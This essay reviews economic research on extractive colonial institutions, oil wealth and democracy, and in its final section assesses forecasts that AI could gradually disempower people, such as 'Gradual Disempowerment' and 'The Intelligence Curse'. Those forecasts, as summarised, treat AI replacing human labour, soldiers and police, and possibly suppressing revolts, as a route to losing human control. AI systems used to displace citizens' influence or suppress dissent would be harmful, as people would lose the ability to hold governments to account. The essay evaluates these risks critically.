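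If democracy raises income, that supports link 1 of the vicious circle, the claim that institutions affect prosperity, but the size of the effect limits that support. A gain of 20 percent multiplies income by 1.2, whereas the settler-mortality study claimed that safer property could make Chile almost 8 times as rich as Nigeria. The 2019 study treats elections as only part of inclusive institutions. It notes that becoming a democracy would not turn North Korea into South Korea, but would only bring it closer to the average of the electoral democracies, which included Bangladesh and Nepal in 2010.

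Limits on rulers may matter more for growth than elections do. Boix tested whether earlier values of one variable help predict later values of another. Income predicted democracy, but not the reverse, while income and limits on the executive each predicted the other. Such tests give weaker evidence of causation than a good instrument would, and the finding on democracy conflicts with the 2019 result. Still, the findings fit a sequence in which limits on rulers encourage growth and growth later brings mass elections.

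The argument that growth brings democracy depends on a version of link 2, the claim that economic power brings political power, so it does not refute that link. In Boix's account, growth spreads wealth and skills to more people, who can then demand a share of power, and it gives the rich less reason to refuse. In the vicious circle, the gains stay with a few. Link 2 can therefore entrench a ruling group or weaken it, depending on who receives the income from growth.

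This offers a way out of the circle, though not a reliable one. It seems to take a decade or more and usually requires a leader to fall, and foreign powers can block it. It may also work badly in former colonies, where it matters most to the theory of extraction. Acemoglu notes that even after elections begin, a landowning elite can spend money to keep its influence over them. Growth is also less likely to break the circle where it adds little to ordinary people's wealth or bargaining power, for example where most of the money comes from oil and goes straight to the government.

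## Do extractive institutions persist and keep places poor?

Extractive institutions can end for reasons other than growth. Spain forced Andean villages to send men to its mines for almost 240 years, then abolished the draft in 1812. If those villages are still poorer than their neighbours, there are two very different possible reasons.

The draft may have done harm that outlasted it, such as land that families never recovered. Or it may have started a vicious circle, in which the people who gain from the rules keep spending part of their gains on defending them. Lasting poverty is consistent with both explanations, but link 4 of the vicious circle, persistence, requires the second. If only the harm has lasted, it can fade, and a government can help by building roads and schools without giving anyone much reason to object. In a vicious circle, a powerful group has a reason to block such repairs.

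### How a boundary comparison works

Colonial governments often imposed forced labour on one area and exempted the area next to it. Villages just inside and just outside such a boundary usually share a climate, a culture and, today, a national government. If incomes change sharply at the old boundary, the institution is a likely cause, and this inference does not depend on settler mortality.

Incomes may also change gradually across a region. Suppose, to invent a case, that villages 10 kilometres inside a boundary have an average income of 80, and villages 10 kilometres outside have 120. If income rises by 1 for each kilometre towards a city on the outer side, the 20 kilometres between them account for 20 of the difference. The jump at the boundary is the remaining 20. Researchers estimate it with a regression of the form

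income = γ × inside + a smooth function of location + other controls,

where "inside" is 1 for places within the boundary and 0 for the rest, and γ is the jump. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

Comparing places on either side of the line works only if nothing else that affects income already changed abruptly there. The comparison also misses any harm that spread evenly to both sides, so it cannot show whether forced labour made Peru as a whole poorer. And because neighbouring places resemble each other, chance patterns can be mistaken for real effects here too.

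### Forced mining labour in Peru

From 1573, more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia had to send one-seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. The Spanish called this draft the mita, after an earlier Inca system. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts on either side of the boundary of the area subject to the mita.

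Officials chose communities close to the mines and high up, because they believed only highlanders could survive the work. Much of the boundary therefore follows the steep edge of the Andes. Dell uses only a stretch in southern Peru where the altitude is the same on both sides. Tax assessments from just before the draft began show no significant difference in what officials thought people on each side could pay.

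In 2001, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 percent less than those outside. The survey reached only 71 districts near the boundary, and when Dell controls for location most flexibly, the estimates are similar in size but not statistically significant. A much larger dataset on children's heights gives firmer support. Stunting is about 6 percentage points more common inside the boundary, in a region where about 40 percent of children are stunted.

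A gap this large is surprising after 189 years. If it had halved every 50 years since 1812, households outside the boundary would have started out about 50 times as rich as those inside, which is impossible among poor farmers. Either the gap narrowed extremely slowly or later events added to it.

Dell suggests that later events did add to it, mainly through land. Large estates (haciendas) competed with the mines for workers, so the Spanish government discouraged them in mita districts and protected communal land instead. In 1689 mita districts had about one hacienda each, which Dell estimates was 11 fewer than they would otherwise have had. In 1821 Peru abolished communal tenure but gave peasants no enforceable titles. When land values rose later in the century, aspiring landowners took peasants' land through the courts or by violence.

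Outside the boundary, established landowners had secure property and political connections, and lobbied successfully for roads. Mita districts now have roughly 30 metres less regional road per square kilometre, a large gap given that they average only 20 metres. Their farming households are between 7 and 23 percentage points less likely to sell any of their crops. Schooling was lower inside the boundary in 1940, but there is little evidence of a difference today.

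This is awkward for a simple theory of extraction, because the districts with a landed elite ended up better off. Dell does not think the landowners meant to help the poor, but argues that they shielded their workers from an even more extractive state. They also used their wealth to get the government to build roads, which supports links 2 and 3. But they lived on the richer side of the boundary, and the government broke up their estates after 1969, while the roads remained. The gap can therefore last without anyone defending it, so Dell's account describes a scar. Landowners who seized peasants' land widened the gap, but they were a new group exploiting weak land rights, not the old beneficiaries of the mines.

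Dell calls the argument about landowners and roads a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that living standards differ.

### Was there really a boundary?

Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history?*, challenge the finding itself. Their study covers 500 Indigenous settlements across modern Peru and includes the encomienda, which gave selected Spaniards the right to extract labour and tribute. They find that forced labour did grave harm, but its effects had nearly disappeared before colonial rule ended. Their shorter account, *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025), reports that the population of affected settlements fell for about a century and then recovered, with no lasting difference in literacy, landownership, road density or light at night, a common stand-in for economic activity.

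Abad and Maurer mainly object that the boundary did not exist in the form Dell assumes. Dell identified the colonial provinces that supplied miners and matched them to modern districts. But a colonial province covered the places where members of its communities lived, so its borders moved when they did. Using records for individual settlements, Abad and Maurer find that communities that had to supply miners were mixed in with exempt ones.

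If Abad and Maurer are right, Dell put some districts on the wrong side of the mita boundary. But random mistakes of this kind normally make the two sides look more alike, so they would not explain why people on one side of Dell's line are poorer and their children shorter. The cause could be the mita or some other difference that happens to follow the line. Abad and Maurer's own result is not decisive either. They examine two labour systems across a whole country, which could hide a local effect of one of them, and light at night is a crude measure in poor farming villages. I think the gap in southern Peru is probably real, but I am less sure that the mita caused it.

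Their account of how forced labour declined is useful whichever side is right about the present. The Spanish crown feared that the holders of encomiendas would become too powerful, and eventually replaced them with salaried officials. Later settlers also wanted workers and offered wages to attract them. Some Indigenous communities paid silver instead of sending men for the draft, and others reported suspiciously large numbers of girls, who were exempt. People who moved to a new community escaped the draft. By 1812 the draft was hardly enforced. So the vicious circle failed here because the people who wanted Indigenous labour competed for it and the workers could leave.

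Migration also changed who lives in these places today. *Unequal Burden* (Guardado 2024) argues that community leaders filled the quotas mostly with low-status men, since nobles were exempt. Poorer families were more likely to die out or move away, and surnames of the Inca nobility are still more common in mita areas. Losing the poorest families would raise average living standards among those who stayed, so a comparison of places today may understate the harm. Dell raises the possibility that the people who fled were instead more skilled or stronger than those who stayed.

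*The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies* (Agüero and Campanario, 2023) follows the gap over time, using the boundary that Abad and Maurer dispute. Peru's economy boomed after 2001, but the gap in household spending stayed at around 30 percent until 2019. Cash payments to poor households across the country narrowed the income gap from about 34 to 29 percent. Among households whose head was born in the 1990s, the income gap is not statistically significant, although that group may be too small to show one. The effect of an ordinary national welfare programme is easier to explain if the gap is left over from past harm than if a local elite is defending it.

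### Rubber concessions in the Congo

In 1892 King Leopold II of Belgium gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the right to extract rubber in the north of the Congo Free State, his personal colony. Their armed guards made men deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. The companies imprisoned, tortured or killed those who fell short, and held their families for ransom. Both companies left in 1906, when the rubber was nearly exhausted and criticism in Europe was growing.

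Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, compare people on either side of the concession boundaries. These followed river basins in territory that Europeans had barely explored, and the land on each side is similar in altitude, rainfall and suitability for malaria. People inside the former concessions have less education, less wealth and worse health today, apparently because of fourteen years of extraction more than a century ago.

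The most likely explanation involves village chiefs. The companies killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the rubber quotas, and colonial rulers often designated particular families as ruling lineages. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of one concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in the former concessions are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. They are also less likely to maintain roads and schools or to settle disputes.

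People from these villages are more trusting and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that bad chiefs led villagers to depend on each other, and that this mutual help reduced the pressure on chiefs to do better. Of the cases in this section, this one comes closest to a self-reinforcing cycle.

Earlier records of local customs show that, before the concessions, village headmen inherited their positions throughout the area inside the boundaries and in about 96 percent of the area within 50 kilometres outside, so the companies did not replace elections with hereditary rule. Many villages outside probably adopted elections later while those inside kept their ruling families, which is what entrenchment would look like. However, the records cover only 11 ethnic groups, and Lowes and Montero do not show the part of the vicious circle that runs through link 2, in which chiefs grow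 rich from office and use the money to keep it.

The harm also seems tied more to the villages than to the people, since an entrenched chief matters much less to someone who can leave. Among second-generation migrants in Gemena, living standards no longer depend on which side of the boundary the family came from, though their attitudes still differ.

### Forced sugar cultivation in Java

From the early 1830s to the 1870s, the Dutch forced villagers in northern Java to grow sugar cane for a network that grew to 94 factories. This was part of the Cultivation System, which also included coffee and other crops and at its peak provided over a third of the Dutch government's revenue. The system was extractive by any reasonable definition. Yet *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2018) finds that people who live within a few kilometres of a former factory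 now consume about 10 percent more than those more than 10 kilometres away.

The Dutch may have chosen promising places for their factories, so Dell and Olken compared the real locations with 1,000 alternative arrangements that would have worked equally well. Each factory needed a river for power, enough land for cane, and some distance from the next factory. Living near a real factory makes a difference to people's incomes and work today, while living near an imaginary one makes little difference. This is good evidence that the factories themselves had an effect.

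Dell and Olken also compare villages just inside and just outside the areas where the Dutch imposed cane growing. Villages inside have more schools and better-educated people, and are no poorer. Here too the Dutch strengthened village heads, who gained control over land and labour and whose positions became hereditary after 1854. But the villages also gained public land, and some of the income from it may have paid for schools. Unaccountable local rulers can therefore do less damage than they seem to have done in the Congo.

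Dell and Olken think the difference lies in what the colonisers had to build. Cane is heavy and needs processing soon after harvest, so the Dutch built factories in the countryside, with roads and railways to the ports. Other food industries grew up nearby and outlasted the sugar. In Peru, by contrast, the mita took men away to distant mines, and in the Congo the rubber needed little more than cutting and drying. *Encomienda, the colonial state, and long-run development in Colombia* (Faguet, Matajira and Sánchez, 2026) describes another case in which institutions that suited the colonisers led to public investment and, over time, greater development.

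This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known and rests on a handful of cases. Dell and Olken stress that the system probably did serious harm to the people who lived under it, and that they cannot say how Java would have fared without Dutch rule. Still, their results show that more intense extraction need not leave a place poorer than its neighbours. This weakens any general rule that extraction leads to later poverty, which is part of link 1. It has little bearing on link 4, because a narrow group can stay in power while a place grows richer.

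### African peoples divided by national borders

National borders allow a similar comparison. Colonial powers drew borders through the homelands of more than 200 African ethnic groups, leaving people with the same culture and similar land under different governments. In *National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa* (2014), Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou use satellite images of nighttime light to measure economic activity on each side. On average, the part of a homeland in the country with better national institutions is no more developed than the other part.

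This is hard to reconcile with the large effects of national institutions estimated in the settler-mortality study. But the effect varies a good deal around the average, and national institutions seem to matter less in areas farther from the capital. This is probably because many African governments have little influence over remote areas, so a law that protects property in the capital may change nothing in a village hundreds of kilometres away. In Korea, by contrast, both governments controlled their whole territory, and the border made a very large difference.

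The finding fits the evidence from the Congo, where village chiefs provide services that the national government does not. It also implies that a ruling group gains less from capturing the state if officials cannot enforce rules in a region, because the group cannot easily use the officials to take wealth from that region or to keep its people from organising.

### Have poor countries been catching up?

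If extractive institutions always perpetuated themselves and kept whole countries poor, poor countries should have trouble catching up with rich ones. They did have trouble for several decades after 1960. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You (2021) find in *Converging to Convergence* that this began to change around 1990. Since about 2000, poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones.

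Policies, institutions and education converged too, mostly in the direction associated with higher incomes. Differences in policies and institutions also became less predictive of growth. This counts against a strict version of link 4, in which bad institutions stay bad. But institutional scores are volatile, and a country with an unusually low score one year will often score higher later, so some of the apparent convergence could be noise. The catch-up in income was also modest. Even if the gap in log income between two countries shrinks by 1 percent a year, it takes about 70 years to halve.

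Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina (2021) object in a comment that the result depends on leaving out country fixed effects. Countries differ in lasting ways, so they may be heading for different levels of income. Ignoring this biases the measured speed of catch-up towards zero, and the bias can change over time even if the way countries grow does not. When they include country effects, they find no major change in the pattern of convergence. Institutions predict growth as well as they did before, and the effect of democracy is, if anything, slightly larger.

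Their objection is a good reason to doubt that institutions have stopped mattering for growth. It is less relevant to whether poor countries stay poor, because country effects remove the lasting differences that link 4 is about. For that question, it makes more sense to simply check whether poorer countries have grown faster.

Robert Maseland's *Is Colonialism History?* (2018) reports that colonial legacies have had a declining impact on African institutions and incomes, and his *Contingent Determinants* (2021) argues more generally that the effects of such deep causes vary over time. We would expect this decline if the effects were damage left by past extraction. But a country can lose its colonial institutions and acquire new extractive ones, as happened in parts of Peru when landowners seized peasants' fields, so a weaker colonial influence does not necessarily mean less extraction.

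The catch-up has faltered. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* for January 2025, average income per head in developing countries other than China and India had grown about half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich countries since 2014. The January 2026 edition reports that about one in four developing economies ended 2025 with a lower income per head than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies had a higher one. These averages aren't directly comparable with Kremer, Willis and You's test, which counts every country equally, and the pandemic explains some of the weak growth. Still, they suggest that the years of rapid catch-up may have been an unusually good period rather than a permanent change.

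Neither poor countries' catch-up with rich ones nor its slowdown shows whether ruling groups have lost power. China closed much of its income gap with the rich world while political power stayed concentrated, and a country can stagnate because of debt or war even if no elite is holding it back. To find out whether extractive institutions perpetuate themselves, researchers would have to track who holds the same offices and fortunes across generations, as Lowes and Montero began to do with village chiefs.

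## Do governments that live on oil become less accountable?

A ruling group has less reason to listen to people whose work and taxes it does not need. Rulers of oil states depend on both less than most rulers do, because an oil field employs few people for the money it brings in, and much of that money goes straight to the government. Researchers can therefore use oil states to test links 2 and 3 of the vicious circle, which they could not do with the settler-mortality regressions. If economic power brings political power, citizens should lose influence when the state's income comes from oil instead of taxes on their wages. If political power sets institutions, rulers should then use their advantage to avoid free elections. Some forecasters compare AI with oil for this reason.

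Evidence from oil states tests only part of link 2. Oil revenue goes to whoever already controls the state, so these cases can show what happens when citizens become less important economically, but not whether a rich private group can use its money to gain power.

### Two predictions about oil money

Political scientists use the term "political resource curse" for the hypothesis that oil income makes governments less accountable. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reports that in most versions, oil gives a ruler a large income, which he can use to lower taxes and reward supporters.

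Scholars disagree about how a ruler with oil income will treat the rest of the population. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, contrast two predictions. Rentier state theory, which grew mainly out of studies of the Middle East, holds that rulers use oil money to buy consent with schools, clinics and other benefits. Formal models, including one by Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier (2004), predict that rulers will keep the money and neglect the population.

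A government that lives on oil may lose money by educating its people. If a hypothetical $1 million school eventually added $10 million to its pupils' wages, a government that taxes wages at 20 percent would collect $2 million. An oil-funded government that taxes wages at 2 percent would collect only $200,000, less than the school cost. It may also fear that educated people will organise against it.

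Both predictions imply that the government becomes less accountable to its people, so researchers can test that shared claim with democracy scores. To tell the two predictions apart, they need data on schooling or health.

### Two centuries of data

*The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a research review by Ross (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. But many oil states were monarchies or colonies before anyone found oil there, so in a simple comparison with other countries, older differences may look like effects of oil.

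Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800 to 2006. They first charted 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only 8 of them and to rise in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Their main regression covers 163 countries and uses Polity's democracy score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In simplified form, it is

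change in score = −0.087 × last year's score + β × last year's oil income + country effect + year effect + other controls.

Oil income is the value of a country's oil and gas production per person, in thousands of dollars. As in the regressions of democracy on income, the effect builds up over time. A lasting rise of $1,000 per person eventually changes the democracy score by β ÷ 0.087. The estimate of β is 0.055, which implies a gain of about 0.6 points. Taken at face value, this estimate means that oil makes countries very slightly more democratic.

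### The nationalizations of the 1970s

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and argue that a curse could not have shown up in most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until Mexico did in 1918. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalized the industry or forced through better contracts, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

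The table shows the percentage chance that a country would become a democracy in a given year, according to Andersen and Ross.

| Period | Oil income below $100 a head | Above $100 | Below $500 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1981, oil made no difference to how often dictatorships became democracies. Afterwards, countries without much oil democratized about twice as often as before, while the major producers did so less often. At the rates in the last two columns, a dictatorship below the $500 line had about a 54 percent chance of becoming a democracy between 1981 and 2002, compared with 15 percent for one above it.

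Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo read their 53 charts. Oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed faster. Charts of oil states alone cannot show this difference, so they cannot show whether those states would have become more democratic without oil. The objection does not apply to the regression with 163 countries, which includes countries without oil.

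Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil in that regression change after a chosen year, and the result depends on which year they choose. The last column below shows each estimate divided by 0.087.

| Effect of oil measured | β (standard error) | Eventual change in score per extra $1,000 a head |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole period | 0.055 (0.019) | +0.6 |
| After 1976 | 0.036 (0.029) | +0.4 |
| After 1980 | −0.099 (0.062) | −1.1 |
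| After 1984 | −0.292 (0.081) | −3.4 |
| After 1990 | −0.183 (0.072) | −2.1 |

With the 1984 break, a country with $2,600 more oil income per person, a fairly typical difference, would eventually score about 9 points lower. That is a moderate effect, though it could be very large for a state such as Kuwait.

The timing fits the explanation only loosely. Nationalizations peaked between 1973 and 1976, but oil's harmful effect becomes statistically clear only when the break is placed in 1982 or later. Andersen and Ross suggest that governments took years to gain full control of the oil money, which then helped them withstand the wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s, but they admit they cannot prove this without better data on nationalization. Oil might also have protected dictators in earlier decades, had they faced similar pressure to democratize.

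Geography is a bigger worry, because eight of the eleven countries that produced more than $500 worth of oil per person in 1970 were Arab states. That region saw little democratization, perhaps for reasons unrelated to oil, such as its monarchies or its foreign alliances. The regression controls for how democratic each country's region is, which helps, but Conley and Kelly's warning against treating neighbours as independent evidence also applies here.

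Newer work has not overturned Haber and Menaldo's long-run result. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) examines whether measurement error, which country fixed effects can make worse, could have hidden a real resource curse. Resource wealth changes so slowly within countries that measurement error alone cannot explain why the effect disappears. But an average over two centuries can be close to zero even if oil has mattered a great deal since 1980.

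### What happens when oil production falls

If oil keeps dictators in power, they should become more vulnerable as oil production falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this in 36 countries whose production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. It measured democracy with a Varieties of Democracy index that rates elections, voting rights and freedom of expression and association. The average score in the sample is 37 on a scale of 0 to 100.

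Relative to the general trend among these oil producers, democracy scores were flat in the ten years before the peak and about 9 points higher fifteen years after it. The gain was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and 8 points in those that peaked earlier, but only the 13-point gain is statistically significant. Among the countries that peaked after 1980, the six largest producers gained about 20 points and the other sixteen gained 14, but with so few countries the difference could be due to chance.

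Other changes fit the theory. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10 percentage points of GDP in the 27 countries with data. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. State violence did not rise in response, and it fell sharply after about ten years.

This is probably the best evidence that oil money itself matters, because a country's culture and religion do not change when its oil production starts to fall. Political upheaval can also cut production, as Iran's revolution did in 1979, but the flat trend before the peak makes that a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. The gain was limited, however. Countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling steadily behind countries without oil. After the peak they mostly stopped falling further behind, but they remained much less democratic.

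### Does existing democracy protect a country?

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption. It remained a democracy, and its people share in the wealth through a public fund. James Robinson, Ragnar Torvik and Thierry Verdier argued in 2006 that institutions which hold politicians to account let countries benefit from resource booms. But Norway was also fairly rich and well educated, so we can't conclude from its success alone that its institutions made the difference.

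Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked for the same pattern in 12 developing countries. They studied the year oil discoveries peaked. They proposed that rulers who expect no more large finds will guard what remains, unless democratic institutions stop them.

They compared each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of countries without such a peak that had similar earlier levels of democracy, income and schooling. Synthetic Cameroon, for example, is 37 percent Nepal, 30 percent Paraguay and 16 percent Tanzania, with smaller shares of three other countries. On Polity's original scale from −10 to 10, the real Cameroon ended up at −4 and the synthetic one at 6.

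On average, democracy was 8 percent lower after the peak than in the synthetic controls. Masi and Ricciuti found no significant effect in India and Colombia, the only two countries that had been highly democratic beforehand. Gabon became more democratic than its control, but they attribute this to reforms that followed mass protests in 1990.

The pattern is suggestive, but some of the comparisons are weak. Synthetic Brazil is 83 percent Portugal, whose dictatorship fell in 1974, a year before Brazil's discoveries peaked. Brazil's apparent loss of democracy over the next decade therefore mostly reflects Portugal's revolution. Synthetic Viet Nam is 36 percent Bulgaria, so the collapse of communism in Europe makes Viet Nam's oil look more harmful than it probably was. Two democracies are also too few to show that democracy protects a country.

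### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil can weaken democracy and still make people healthier. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made their first major resource discoveries after 1950. The discoveries raised income per head, improved education and reduced infant mortality, but also weakened democratic institutions. Earlier studies often found that oil harmed health and schooling, partly because they compared oil states with equally rich countries. Eibl and Hertog point out that this comparison makes oil states look bad, since most would have been much poorer without oil.

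Outcomes also vary widely around the average. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. The rate fell by about 7 percent a year in Oman and 2 percent in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison somewhat favors Oman, because its oil revenue began in the 1960s, about three decades before Equatorial Guinea's boom.

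Oman's government at first spent little on its people. In 1968, after oil money had begun to arrive, Sultan Said's budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats that schooling was dangerous: "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". His reasoning was almost exactly the same as the reasoning in the models that predict neglect.

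A Marxist rebellion that began in the southern region of Dhofar changed the policy. By 1970 a second movement was threatening the rest of the country, and that July Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Both Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Growing oil revenue let Qaboos pay for both schools and soldiers, and defence still took 45 percent of spending in 1975.

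Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide broad welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle has kept the oil wealth to itself. To test the argument, they compared oil states that faced such threats with similar oil states that did not. Over the 15 years after a threat emerged, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states. Separatist movements did not consistently improve welfare, probably because schools and clinics do little to satisfy people who want their own country. Nor did threats to the central government consistently improve welfare in countries without oil, whose rulers had less money to spend.

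The confidential British reports on Oman are good evidence of motive because they describe what the rulers feared at the time. The wider result is less certain because it holds clearly only for left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand redistribution. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil, so they have not confirmed that such rulers neglect welfare by default.

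Even Oman's success did not make its government accountable. Omanis got schools and clinics but not the power to remove the sultan. Their influence came from the danger that they would join a rebellion, not from their work or taxes. Eibl and Hertog find that repression also tends to rise after such threats.

### How firm is the average effect?

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was large enough to matter but varied considerably between regions. Pooling studies reduces the role of chance, but it cannot remove errors the studies share. For example, dictatorships often publish incomplete data, so studies that drop countries with missing figures tend to leave out some of the most relevant cases.

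The evidence is strongest that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say that researchers still disagree about whether a general curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, describe a related view that oil stabilizes whatever regime is already in place. On this view, oil would stabilize democracy in Norway and authoritarian rule in Saudi Arabia.

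Guyana is a recent test of how oil affects an elected government. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the theory predicts. They see serious threats to its democracy, but attribute them to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and to politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules. However, Guyana began producing oil only in 2019, so its institutions may still weaken.

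Oil has probably helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, though regional differences make the size of the effect uncertain. The institutions in place when oil money arrives probably matter a great deal, but the evidence is thinner, and holding elections may not be enough to prevent this effect. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* suggests that a broader set of economic and political institutions influences the effect more than the previous type of regime does. For link 2, this research gives decent support to the claim that people struggle to gain political power when their government does not need their taxes, but much less to the claim that they lose power they already have.

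## What AI disempowerment forecasts take from this research

Forecasts of gradual disempowerment mostly depend on the less supported claim, that people lose power they already have. Citizens of rich democracies can vote, strike and organise, and forecasters argue that AI could make these powers much less effective. They draw on research about oil states and colonial institutions, but some of the works they cite do not support their claims.

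### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an attempt by AI to seize power. It claims that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today largely because all three need people to function. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and they will then have less reason to give people what they want.

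Governments need people's taxes, their work, and their service as soldiers and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. AI could weaken all these constraints at once. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to interpret them.

This argument uses link 2 in reverse, since people who lose their economic role lose political influence. It also needs link 3, because governments must then change the rules or stop enforcing them. Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Acemoglu's work. They rely on Charles Tilly's 1990 history of European states for the claim that dependence on citizens made governments more responsive, and on a 1987 book about Arab oil states for the claim that governments that depend less on citizens are less responsive. Both sources fit the claims, although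 later research on oil supports the claims better for dictatorships than for democracies.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite an article by Agustina Paglayan, which fits less well with their argument that states built schools because they depended on their citizens. Paglayan writes about the "violent origins" of public schooling and argues that rulers built schools because they feared disorder, not because they needed skilled workers. Rulers would still have that motive if people lost their jobs, but not if AI could suppress any revolt.

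The second part of the argument is that losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments decide who can own what and which contracts are valid. Culture is another route, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing both public attitudes and policy. Even a sensible remedy can backfire. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the companies that own it and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

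Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because many of them live mainly on public money and do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. This suggests votes can protect people who contribute little to the economy. But other people's work pays for pensions, and pensioners' children and former colleagues expect to need pensions themselves one day. Pensioners' influence therefore may not show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

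Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss of influence to be effectively irreversible, which is a very strong form of link 4. In the vicious circle, a narrow group defends rules that benefit it, but in their scenario no group has to plan or defend anything, because each company and government follows its own incentives. Even the owners of AI companies could lose control. Studies of entrenched elites therefore don't directly test this version of link 4.

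### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explicitly compares AI with oil. It argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because they produce income or could threaten those in power. A government that earned its money from AI would lose the first reason, as an oil-funded government does when a school would add less to tax revenue than it costs. The argument depends on links 2 and 3, and also on link 4 if the neglect is to last.

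Drago and Laine say that resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, and they cite two papers by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson. One is "Reversal of Fortune", which they misdate to 2009. That paper includes reserves of oil, gold and other minerals only as control variables, to check that resources do not explain the reversal among former colonies. In the regression that uses towns in 1500, the resource measures have no statistically significant effect on income. The main sample also leaves out Saudi Arabia, one of Drago and Laine's examples.

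The other source is *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2005), the published version of their 2004 paper. It argues that good institutions are more likely where rulers can capture only limited "rents", meaning income they can take without producing anything. That is a theoretical reason to expect a resource curse, not evidence that one exists. The research on oil and democracy would have been a better source, though it supports a narrower claim. Oil seems to help dictators stay in power, but Smith found that major discoveries raised incomes and improved health.

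Drago and Laine expect AI to cause a stronger resource curse than oil does. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace those people, and it will not run out. If they are right, AI states would also lack one way to ease the curse, because oil states' democracy scores tended to rise after their oil production peaked.

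They see strong democratic institutions and an economy that still needs human work as the two main ways to avoid the curse. Their evidence for the first includes Norway and the study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which only two countries had been highly democratic beforehand. They give little weight to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's rulers to build schools, because a government could return to repression once the threat had passed, and AI surveillance and drones might prevent it from arising.

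Another weakness of the comparison with oil is that AI profits go first to private companies. A government that depended on taxing a few companies might end up serving them, and this part of link 2 cannot be tested with evidence from oil states.

### A tax on AI tokens

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage tax on what companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. They want governments to adopt it soon, before AI revenue removes governments' incentive to look after citizens. Their case for acting soon depends on links 2, 3 and 4.

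Irwin and colleagues cite the same two papers for the resource curse as Drago and Laine do, so the citations have the same problem. Irwin and colleagues also say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for schools and clinics.

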